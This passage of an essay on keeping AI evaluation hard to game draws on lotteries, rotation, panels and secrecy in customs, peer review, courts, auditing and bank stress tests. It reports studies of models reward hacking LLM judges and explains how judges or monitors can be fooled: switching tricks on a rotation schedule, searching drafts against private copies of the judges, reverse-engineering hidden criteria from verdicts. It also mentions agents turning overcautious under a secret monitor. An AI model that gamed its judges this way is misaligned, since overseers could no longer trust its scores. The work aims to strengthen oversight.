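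After seeing an early version of the research, the head of customs handed the lottery to an outside company, GasyNet, in November 2017. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but returned about four months later. The computer system was meant to notify GasyNet of each new declaration, and customs staff had apparently found a way to turn off these notices for short periods. About 7% of declarations never entered the lottery, and a disproportionate share of them went to the inspectors whom brokers had favoured before. Suspicious pairings stayed rare among the declarations GasyNet did assign.

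The new lottery therefore assigned every case it received fairly, but the manipulation moved to the step before it. Chalendard and colleagues found the gap by comparing the declarations that cleared customs with those that GasyNet had assigned. An organisation that picks evaluators for AI systems at random could make both comparisons from its own logs, if the people who can alter the assignments can't also alter the logs.

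### Lotteries among experts

Almost any customs declaration can go to any inspector, but few scientists can judge a given paper, so large computer science conferences can't draw reviewers at random from the whole pool without losing expertise. Their software usually scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, based partly on the paper's similarity to the reviewer's own work and partly on *bids*, in which reviewers list the papers they would like to review. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total score. Some reviewers have exploited this by bidding for their friends' papers and giving them favorable reviews.

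Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a compromise in which the organisers cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. An algorithm finds the probabilities that give the highest expected match score under that cap, then draws the actual assignment from them. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible score.

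They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, this reviewer could be certain of getting the paper even if they were only the eighth-best match and would never have received it without bidding. The cap reduced that chance to 50%. It occasionally made manipulation slightly more likely to succeed for poorly matched reviewers, because a lottery spreads each paper over more possible reviewers, but their chance stayed below 50%.

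The reviewing platform OpenReview has offered this method since 2021, and the AI conference AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studied the 2022 conference, which had 8,450 papers, and estimated that the randomness reduced review quality very little. The study measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence, which may miss some of the loss.

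The cap gives less protection against a group, whose members each have a separate chance of getting the paper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, worked out how the risk grows with the size of the group and tested this in simulated conferences. Suppose a paper gets four reviewers from a pool of 10,000, and its author belongs to a ring of 20 people who have agreed to praise one another's papers. If the conference draws reviewers purely at random, the chance that at least one of the author's 19 allies gets the paper is about 4 × 19 / 9,999, or 0.76%. But if each ally can bid for the paper and each bid succeeds with probability *π*, that chance is at least

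1 − (1 − *π*)<sup>19</sup>,

which is 86% when *π* is only 10%. This minimum does not depend on the size of the pool, so a larger conference is no safer.

| How the conference assigns reviewers | Share of the ring's papers accepted because of collusion |
|---|---|
| Purely at random | 0.24% |
| 10% of allies' bids succeed | 42.7% |
| 30% of allies' bids succeed | 71.0% |

The conference would have to grant fewer than 0.55% of such bids, far below a 50% cap, to keep the chance of an ally getting the paper below 10%. These figures come from simulated reviewers who always bid for and praise their allies' papers, so they show what a determined ring could achieve but don't measure how much collusion occurs at real conferences.

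Randomness doesn't necessarily break up two-way deals either. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) created an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and counted the pairs of reviewers who had bid for each other's papers and received them. The usual method and a capped lottery each produced 86 such pairs. A lottery that also rewards spreading the probability more widely, a version of which the NeurIPS conference used in 2024 and 2025, produced 117. Both lotteries had a cap of 90%, loose enough to leave many assignments nearly certain. Adding a direct penalty for such pairs left only one and lowered the match score by 2.6%.

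Conferences could also give bids less influence. Saveski and colleagues found that giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's past work improved the quality of reviews, so organisers might lose little by relying less on bids. But Jecmen and colleagues warn that reviewers can manipulate almost anything the software uses, including the list of papers they claim to have written.

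### Randomising the criteria

A model in training faces the random choice of overseer many times, so the average reward for each trick shapes what it learns. If a coin toss picks one of two judge models for each answer, a trick that fools only one of them earns half as much on average as it would if that judge graded every answer, while good work that both judges accept loses nothing. By Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula, the model should take about twice as long to adopt the trick. It could still adopt the trick eventually if the trick succeeded more often than its honest attempts.

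Developers who have only one judge model can randomise its rubric instead. In *Rubric Dropout*, researchers removed a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three, and scored the model on the rest. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, whose rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria. The training judge was an OpenAI model, and the gold judge was an Anthropic model that cost about twenty times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges used the full rubrics to grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

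The model made 16 attempts at each question, all graded on the same criteria. The training method, GRPO, compares the attempts in a group, so drawing criteria separately for each attempt would have let some score higher just by getting easier criteria.

The largest improvement came from the 8-billion-parameter model on science questions:

| | All criteria kept | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
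|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Fall from the peak by step 600 | 21.5 points | 18.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Criteria that the training judge passed but the gold judge failed, steps 400–600 | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

Dropping half the criteria reduced the reward hacking but did not stop it, since the gold score still fell by 16.4 points. The model trained on the full rubric eventually filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training all its science answers reached the maximum length. The models trained with dropout did better mostly on criteria that called for analysis. By step 600, for example, the gold judge passed the model trained with half the criteria dropped on 56% of the criteria that asked for a comparison, compared with 42% for the model trained on the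 full rubric.

On medical questions, the same model's late gold score rose only from 28.2 to 30.1. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered it to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

Almost every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained twice on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. Its late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Since those two runs differ by 3.1 points, the larger model's two-point gain on medical questions could be chance. The seven-point gain on science questions is more convincing because it is more than twice that difference, although nobody has measured how much the science runs vary.

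### Why random criteria slow the gaming

Dropout does not make a trick score lower than honest work on average. If each criterion counts half the time, the average points from a trick and from a good answer both fall by half. The two differ in how reliably they earn points.

Suppose one answer leads the others because it satisfies a single criterion worth ten points, and another leads because it satisfies ten criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by five points on average. But the first answer's lead is either ten points or zero, while the second's is between three and seven points about 89% of the time. Training should therefore reinforce the second kind of answer more steadily. *Rubric Dropout* presents this argument as an intuition rather than an established explanation. If it is right, it would explain why dropout delays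 the decline without removing its cause.

The argument fails when a rubric repeats a requirement. One medical rubric, for a question about a childhood elbow injury, has three criteria that are met by stating that the injury becomes less common after age 5. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the same sentence earns points in seven steps out of eight. In general, if each criterion is dropped with probability *f* and *r* criteria repeat one requirement, the requirement disappears with probability *f<sup>r</sup>*. Dropping the copies together raises this to *f*. Similarly, choosing among reviewers at random doesn't make a blind spot they all share harder to exploit.

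The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. The grouping was imperfect, and in the elbow rubric it separated two criteria that both required a peak age of 2 to 3 years. Dropping groups still raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across three model sizes and two subjects. The 2.8 comes from the set-up they ran twice, using the later run of each method. The earlier runs would have shown a loss of 1.1 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

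The same training judge also graded every subset of the criteria. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-praising answers got their judge to accept almost any criterion as met. If a model finds a similar trick for the training judge, the trick will work whichever criteria remain.

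## Do rotation and panels help?

Under rotation, overseers take turns, which limits how long anyone can study, befriend or pressure one of them. On a panel, several overseers judge the same work and a rule such as majority vote combines their verdicts, so a cheat has to fool more than one overseer at once.

### Waiting for a lenient judge

South Carolina's trial judges travel from county to county and typically hold court in each for a week. *Analyzing the Effects of Judicial Rotation on Criminal Sentencing* (Ata, Hester and colleagues) reports that the average county saw 13 different judges in 2000–2001. The South Carolina Code of Laws (2023) requires the chief justice to set the roster each December for the whole following year.

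More than 98% of sentenced cases ended in a plea bargain. Hester (2017), in *Judicial Rotation as Centripetal Force*, interviewed 13 of the judges and found that defendants could wait to plead guilty until a lenient judge arrived. The most lenient judges sentenced so many people that they became known as "plea judges".

Waiting gives a defendant more chances of getting a lenient judge, much as refiling does for a plaintiff. If a fifth of judges are lenient and a randomly chosen one visits each week, a choice of four weeks raises the chance of getting a lenient judge from 20% to 59%. A published roster also shows the defendant which week to choose. Rotation helps against this only if the court, not the defendant, sets the date.

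Ata and colleagues estimated how much defendants gained by waiting. When they applied each judge's sentencing habits to the same set of defendants, the average sentence ranged from 44.6 months under one judge to 62.0 under another. They then simulated defendants who chose a judge by weighing the length of the sentence against the burden of waiting. Sentences became shorter when judges traveled more and when defendants had more time to wait, but by at most about 10% on average, partly because lenient judges' calendars filled up.

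The court data record who sentenced each defendant but not which judges the defendant avoided, so the simulation assumes judge shopping instead of measuring it. With the real schedule and a four-week wait, simulated sentences averaged 50.3 months, compared with 54.3 in the data. The difference may mean that real defendants shopped less freely.

Although South Carolina had no formal sentencing guidelines, its sentences also varied less between counties than those in most states that had them. Hester attributes this partly to judges and prosecutors sharing ideas as the judges travelled, and partly to the shopping itself, which led other judges to bring their sentences closer to the plea judges' to keep cases moving. Sentencing became more consistent, but around a level that the most lenient judges had helped to set.

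### Learning local habits

In North Carolina, judges move every six months among the districts of one region. The state adopted rotation in 1868, mainly to stop judges from becoming too close to local people. *When in Rome... On Local Norms and Sentencing Decisions* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2019) used about 344,000 felony decisions to test whether newly arrived judges adopted local habits anyway. It took the average sentence given by long-serving judges for each type of crime in each district as the local norm, and measured how far newer judges' sentences were from it.

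Judges' sentences in an unfamiliar district were on average 24 days closer to the local norm by their hundredth case than in their first. Their sentences did not shift this way in their home districts, presumably because they already knew the norm. Large differences between districts also remained. After adjusting for the type of crime and the defendant, Galbiati and colleagues found that sentences varied about twice as much between districts as between judges.

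A newcomer who moves towards a local norm may be learning something useful about the place. Galbiati and colleagues treat this as a trade-off, because a judge who stays long enough to learn local conditions may also come under local influence. South Carolina's shorter visits might explain why its counties differed less, but the two states also differ in their sentencing rules and in how they choose judges.

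Rotation weakened one predictable influence on judges in North Carolina, who face elections in their home districts. Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues found in *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* that felony sentences rose as contested elections approached. The increase came from judges sitting in their home districts, while those working elsewhere did not significantly change their sentences.

### What an auditor takes away

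US rules require the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over to a colleague after a set term. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied handovers that took place from 2008 to 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their data covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 of these handovers.

The study found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. But the rotation rule limits how long partners can stay, so the study can't show what would happen after twenty years with the same client.

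After a new audit partner took over, audit hours rose and fees fell, and both changes reversed over the partner's term. The new partner probably needed the extra hours to learn the business. Firms reduced this loss of knowledge by having the successor shadow the outgoing partner first. But shadowing could also pass on the old partner's assumptions and weaken the fresh look that rotation is supposed to provide.

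A new partner inherits the firm's files and methods, whereas a new firm starts with much less. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), an earlier version of the research, found that changes of audit firm were more disruptive than compulsory changes of partner. But companies may change firms because something has already gone wrong, so this doesn't show how disruptive a compulsory change of firm would be.

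### Rotating judge models

No published experiments seem to rotate judge models on a schedule during training. If two judges alternated for equal periods, each trick would earn the same average reward over many cycles as it would if a coin toss chose the judge each time. But with a schedule, unlike with a coin toss, a system that could tell which judge was active could switch tricks whenever the judge changed.

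Rotation could also undo earlier fixes. When developers find a trick that fools one judge, they can add a warning to that judge's instructions, as Liu and colleagues did. A new judge without the warning may accept the trick again. Passing on the instructions is easier than training a new auditor, but a warning written for one model may not work on another.

### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose three reviewers each wrongly pass 20% of bad work, and their errors are independent. A majority passes a bad piece if exactly two reviewers err or all three do:

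3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If all three must approve, the rate falls to 0.2³ = 0.8%. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20% under either rule.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Suppose one bad piece in ten gets past every reviewer, and each reviewer independently passes 11% of the rest. Each reviewer then still passes about 20% of bad pieces overall.

| Reviewers' errors | Bad work passed by majority | Bad work passed if all must approve |
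|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| One bad piece in ten fools everybody | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

The small shared blind spot barely affects the majority vote but removes most of the benefit of requiring everyone's approval. That rule also rejects more good work. If each reviewer independently rejects 20% of good work, a majority vote rejects 10.4% of it, while requiring everyone's approval rejects 48.8%.

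### Searching for the case that fools everyone

These rates apply to an author who submits bad work without knowing what will pass. An author with private copies of the reviewers can keep drafting until all three copies approve. If each reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same draft, the approved draft is then certain to pass. Finding it takes 125 bad drafts on average if the reviewers' errors are independent, and about ten with the shared blind spot.

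Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed this kind of search for judges who give scores. Suppose an author picks the draft with the highest average score from *J* judges. If each judge's error has variance *σ*², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the panel's average error is

*v* = *σ*² (1/*J* + *ρ*(*J* − 1)/*J*).

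Averaging the scores of four judges cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%.

Searching makes the remaining error more harmful. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and the judges are right on average, the chosen draft's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

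√(2*v* log *K*),

where *K* is the number of drafts. For 100 drafts and a *σ* of one point, that limit is 3.0 points for a single judge, 1.5 for four independent judges and 2.4 for four judges with a correlation of 0.5. An author who tries 10,000 drafts raises the last figure to 3.4, so the correlated panel gives a weaker guarantee against that author than one judge gives against an author with 100 drafts.

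Comparing the judges' scores won't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives confident-sounding answers an extra point, the scores look exactly as they would if those answers really were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding such an error requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

They also tested panels on school mathematics problems, using 32 answers per problem from a small model that was right 3% of the time. With five judges, the answer with the highest average score was correct on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Panels of five chose correctly about three percentage points more often than single judges on average, and overstated the chosen answers' quality less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including using only the harshest judge's score, did not clearly beat the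 average.

### Do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Two studies suggested that language models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or basic design. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved.

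Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel. Nine judge models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. If two judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a panel of *k* judges carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

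independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

The nine-judge panel reached 72.0% accuracy, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

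Kohli deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an overseer needs trusted answers to know which judge is best. Without them, a panel can be a good choice. *Who judges the judges* (Dussert, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families matched human judgements better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

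Newer and more accurate judges share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges who each erred 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of questions if their errors were independent, and on about 5% at 7.7 times that rate.

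| Panel | Independent votes it is worth | Majority accuracy, general questions | Majority accuracy, safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 / 2.3 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 / 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 3.8 / 3.1 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The paired figures are for the general and the safety questions. On the general questions, the three leading models made overlapping errors but were still far more accurate than the small ones, so independence alone doesn't make a good panel. Adding weaker judges provided more independent evidence but gave the best majority vote only on the safety questions.

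Some of the overlap in leading models' errors may come from the test itself. If a reference label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake, and a few wrong labels matter more when judges rarely err. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the small models. This hardly changed the correlation on the general questions, but the adjustment wouldn't remove the effect of wrong labels.

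A panel's membership can also bias its verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to model family in all four families it tested. A developer that chose its own panel could therefore benefit from including more judges from a favourable family.

### Training against a panel

Well before these measurements, Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking, as Afrin and Shihab recount. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that combining models helped more when they already differed before their final training on human preferences. But some tricks worked on every model in a combination, so reward hacking was not eliminated.

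Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, repeated the idea with judge models from four families. They trained a small model on school mathematics and asked the judges whether each answer was correct. The reward was the judges' average log probability of "Yes". One judge was the model itself, which changed as it trained, and the other three stayed fixed.

Averaging the logarithms is stricter than averaging the probabilities, because a single confident objection lowers the reward much more. If three judges are 99% sure that an answer is correct and the fourth gives it a 1% chance, the ordinary average is 74.5%. Averaging the logarithms gives the same reward as if all four judges had put the chance at about 31%.

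The model still learned to exploit the panel. Its reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but after extended training its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. It had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that got wrong answers past most of the judges. In an earlier run with only itself as judge, its answers had included assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

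Giving the judge the true answer worked better than adding judges. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and at 1% it declined only slightly. These runs used the model itself as the only judge. The logarithm may help explain why so few questions were enough, because a judge that has the true answer can impose a very large penalty on a wrong one. The experiment used small models on problems with numerical answers, so it doesn't show that 1% would be enough for essays or research.

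Training also changes the error rates used to calculate a panel's reliability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small models against single judges that did not see the right answers. In one pairing, the judge passed 22% of wrong answers at first and 54% late in training. If three judges each passed 54% of wrong answers and their errors were independent, a majority would pass 56%, slightly more than one judge alone, because majority voting magnifies an error rate above one half. Requiring all three to approve would reduce the figure to 16%, but only if their errors stayed independent while the model trained against them.

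### What makes a panel worth its cost

A new reviewer is worth adding if they catch what the others miss. The panel in which one bad piece in ten fools everybody and all three reviewers must approve passes 10.1% of bad work. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would lower this only to 10.0%. A fourth reviewer who misses half of all bad work, but whose misses are independent of the others', would lower it to 5.1%. That reviewer's false alarms would also block more good work, so it might be better to treat their objection as a reason for a closer look than as a veto.

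Judges with different instructions or developers may still make many of the same errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on the general questions, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Two copies of a small model that differed only in the random seed used in training shared more errors than different models did, and the second copy added only about a tenth of an independent vote. Errors were much less correlated between leading and small models (0.07 on average), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

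Adding a judge with different information can be more useful than adding another judge who reads the same text. A judge that knows the true answer is harder to persuade, as the mathematics experiment showed. When an agent reports on its own work, one judge could read the report while another reads the log of what the agent did.

Using different methods helps for a similar reason. Running a program can expose a fault that several judge models miss when they read the explanation of its code, and confident wording doesn't affect the result. Tests can still be incomplete, so reading the code is also useful for finding faults they don't cover.

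Human panel members can judge differently from AI models. Kohli found that human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' did, although the comparison favours people because human votes also defined the right answers. People are too expensive to review everything, and Dussert proposes sending them the cases on which AI judges disagree. That part of the proposal is untested, and Dussert's study covered only 49 cases and four small models.

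If people reviewed only the disagreements, they would also miss the errors that all the AI judges share. Of 1,000 bad pieces submitted to the three-reviewer panel with the shared blind spot, about 101 would receive unanimous approval and never reach a person. If people also checked a random 5% of unanimous approvals, they would see about five of those pieces. Most would still go undetected, but recognising the fault in even one could show the developers what all their judges were missing.

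## Does keeping the overseer secret help?

Lotteries, rotation and panels all change who judges a piece of work. An organisation can instead keep the same overseer and hide its identity, its criteria, its past verdicts, and which work it will check and when. Past verdicts matter because a system that can study enough of them may be able to work out the rest.

### Hiding which task counts

The economic case for secrecy starts with an employer who wants two tasks done and a worker who knows which is easier. If the employer announces the reward for each, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analysed what happens when the employer keeps the worker unsure which task will earn more.

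Suppose a researcher has ten hours to divide between checking facts and polishing prose. An hour of checking adds 1 point for accuracy, and an hour of polishing adds 1.1 points for style. If the reviewer counts both equally, the researcher spends all ten hours polishing. Suppose instead that the reviewer counts only one of the two, chosen by a secret coin toss. Ten hours of polishing then scores either 11 points or nothing, while an even split scores at least 5.

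A researcher who dislikes risk will split the time between polishing and checking. If the researcher's satisfaction rises with the square root of the points earned, for example, the best plan is 5.2 hours of polishing and 4.8 of checking. But a researcher who cares only about the average number of points will still polish for all ten hours, because that earns 5.5 points on average, while an even split earns 5.25.

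Secrecy therefore works here by exposing the worker to risk, and Ederer and colleagues count that risk as its main drawback, since a worker who dislikes risk may want higher pay to accept it. They find that secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. If an hour of polishing added 10 points in the example, even the cautious researcher would spend 9.1 hours on it. The coin toss also has to cover every quality that matters, because hiding the choice between accuracy and style won't produce originality if the reviewer never rewards it.

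A model in training is more like the researcher who cares only about average pay, because training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average. Hiding which quality counts should therefore change a model's behaviour less than a cautious employee's. Still, the *Rubric Dropout* experiments suggest that varying the criteria can at least slow gaming. A reviewer who can measure both qualities could instead base pay on the lower score, which requires no secrecy. Even a researcher who cares only about average pay would then aim for about 5.2 points in each.

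### When appeals courts name the judges

Panels of judges decide most US federal appeals. Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found that only one appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, told the parties in civil cases well before the hearing who their judges would be. It did so partly to encourage them to settle and so reduce its workload. Jordan found signs that this worked, but called the effect "far from dramatic".

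Under the settlement formula given earlier, knowing the judges' names should make settlement more likely only if it brings the two sides' estimates closer together. Jordan attributes the weak effect partly to how much the names reveal and partly to how litigants respond to them. Settling an appeal may also save less money, because the parties have already paid for the earlier proceedings.

Naming the panel before the briefs are due could also let lawyers write for particular judges, for instance by building an argument on one judge's past opinions. A court can easily prevent this by waiting to name the panel until the briefs are in. But Jordan's conclusion about settlement doesn't show how much lawyers would change their briefs if they knew the panel. And if the judges' names reveal little about how a case will be decided, hiding them does little to stop lawyers from gaming the decision.

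### The stolen inspection lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of the audits that US accounting firms carry out, and keeps its selection confidential. In 2014 it found that 46% of the KPMG audits it had inspected were deficient, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that from 2015 to 2017, senior members of KPMG's national office obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, along with its selection criteria. They also learned which parts of each audit the inspectors would focus on.

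According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), KPMG altered past audit work after receiving stolen data from the PCAOB, which inspects audits. The firm paid the $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data* reports that the firm's inspection results improved substantially.

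A leak like this can mislead an overseer. Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 460 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 50 at random. The inspectors should find about 23 deficient audits. If the firm learns which 50 they chose and repairs those files, they find none, although about 437 deficient audits remain. The measured deficiency rate falls from about 46% to zero, while the true rate falls only to about 43.7%. Inspectors who believe their list is secret have no reason to doubt the improvement.

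The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* alleged that the data leaked through the board's employees. One downloaded inspection materials before leaving for a job at KPMG, and kept receiving more from an inspector who later joined the firm too. A third employee allegedly passed on inspection plans while seeking a job there. Keeping the data secret depended on people who had reason to want a job at the firm they were inspecting.

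KPMG could use the lists because it could still change its files. If firms had been required to deposit sealed copies of their files before the board drew its sample, a stolen list would have been much less useful. The overseer of an AI agent can fairly easily take the same precaution by copying the agent's work and logs to storage the agent can't alter before choosing what to check. The choice has to stay secret only until the agent can no longer change the work being checked.

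### The bank tests

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. The results of this *stress test* help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years, the Federal Reserve published the recession scenario and described its models in general terms, but withheld the full equations. It released more detail in 2019, and acknowledged in its *Dodd-Frank Act Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2020) that full transparency would have drawbacks.

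In October 2025 the Federal Reserve changed course. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it proposed to publish full documentation of the 21 models every year and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The Fed released the first set of equations and coefficients with the proposal.

Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, opposed this in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. They could also make their balance sheets look safer around the test date, or buy temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. If many banks crowded into the same assets, one error in the models could endanger all of them. Barr also objected that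 the Federal Reserve had published the models before asking whether it should, since it could not take them back.

The proposal acknowledges that disclosure could help banks minimise their capital requirements in this way, but concludes that the benefits justify the costs. Barr noted that it does not estimate how much gaming would lower capital.

Before the 2008 crisis, a US regulator ran stress tests on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, using a model that the law required it to publish. The Money and Banking blog post *Transparent stress tests?* recounts that the tests never exposed the companies' huge shortage of capital, and it treats this as gaming. But the researchers it quotes suggest that the disclosure rule may have kept the model from changing, so the case may be better evidence that published models become outdated.

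The banks' trade groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024, claiming that the test violated due process and the law on how agencies make rules, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The House Financial Services Committee responded to the worry about gaming in a statement, arguing that if banks did better on a published test without becoming safer, the fault would lie in the models and not in publishing them.

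That argument is correct, because a bank can't game a model that measures risk accurately. But the Federal Reserve describes its models as simplified representations of reality, so they will always contain some errors. Secrecy makes those errors harder to exploit while the Fed looks for them. Disclosure lets more people look for them, but the new rules also delay important fixes by requiring public comment first.

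Secrecy can also deter good behaviour, as Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, showed with a theoretical model. Suppose a bank gains 1 from a sound loan if it passes the test, and loses 9 if the loan makes it fail. If the regulator's model wrongly treats 15% of sound loans as dangerous, and the bank can't tell which, a sound loan earns on average

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5.

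The bank therefore makes none of these loans. If it could see the model, it would avoid only the 15% that the model misclassifies. But it would also learn which dangerous loans the model classifies as safe.

Leitner and Williams found that a regulator can restore the lost lending by making the test easier. In the example, the average payoff rises to 0.5 if the test wrongly fails only 5% of sound loans, though an easier test may also pass more dangerous loans. Some disclosure may still be the better policy, for example if capital shortfalls do relatively little harm. An AI agent could become overcautious in the same way if it didn't know what its monitor would block and lost a lot whenever it was blocked.

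The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only vote against. Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) reported in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on a Chinese financial news site, that the final rules largely follow the proposal. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

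The Federal Reserve kept some secrecy. Under the proposal, the test uses banks' balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that the Federal Reserve can publish each year's scenarios once banks can no longer adjust those balance sheets. For banks with large trading businesses, part of the test applies to their positions on a single day. The proposal lets the Federal Reserve pick that day from a full year instead of a five-month period, which makes it more expensive for banks to look safe only for the test.

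Nobody can yet say whether disclosure has increased gaming. Bao reports that large banks all passed the 2026 test and then paid record sums to shareholders, but they had all passed before. If capital fell later, it would also be hard to tell whether gaming was the cause, because the Federal Reserve changed the models when it published them. Barr calculated that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 tests, even without gaming. The Federal Reserve expected changes to another model to offset most of this.

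Barr's warning about outdated tests has some early support. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to freeze banks' capital buffers instead of updating them from that year's test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) blamed the comment process for the proposed freeze.

### How verdicts wear a secret out

An overseer that keeps its criteria secret can still reveal them through its verdicts. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and anyone may submit answers and see the exact score. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can answer "true" to everything and then change one answer at a time. Each change raises or lowers the score by one point, so after 1,001 submissions they know every answer.

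A cruder method gives useful results sooner. The contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers. Whenever a sheet scores below half, they reverse all its answers. They then take a majority vote of the 100 sheets on each question. The combined sheet should score about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and 1,000 random sheets would raise this to about 79%. If the test has *n* questions and the contestant submits *k* sheets, the gain over guessing is roughly

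(1/*π*) √(*k* / *n*)

as long as *k* is much smaller than *n*. The contestant would gain nothing on new questions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied how many questions of this kind a hidden data set can answer before its answers become misleading. The questions are *adaptive*, meaning that each may depend on earlier answers. When the set gives exact answers, the number it can safely support grows in proportion to its size. Adding a suitable amount of random noise to each answer makes the number grow with the square of the size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and including later refinements, a set of *n* items can answer about

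*τ*²*n* questions without noise, and *τ*⁴*n*² with it,

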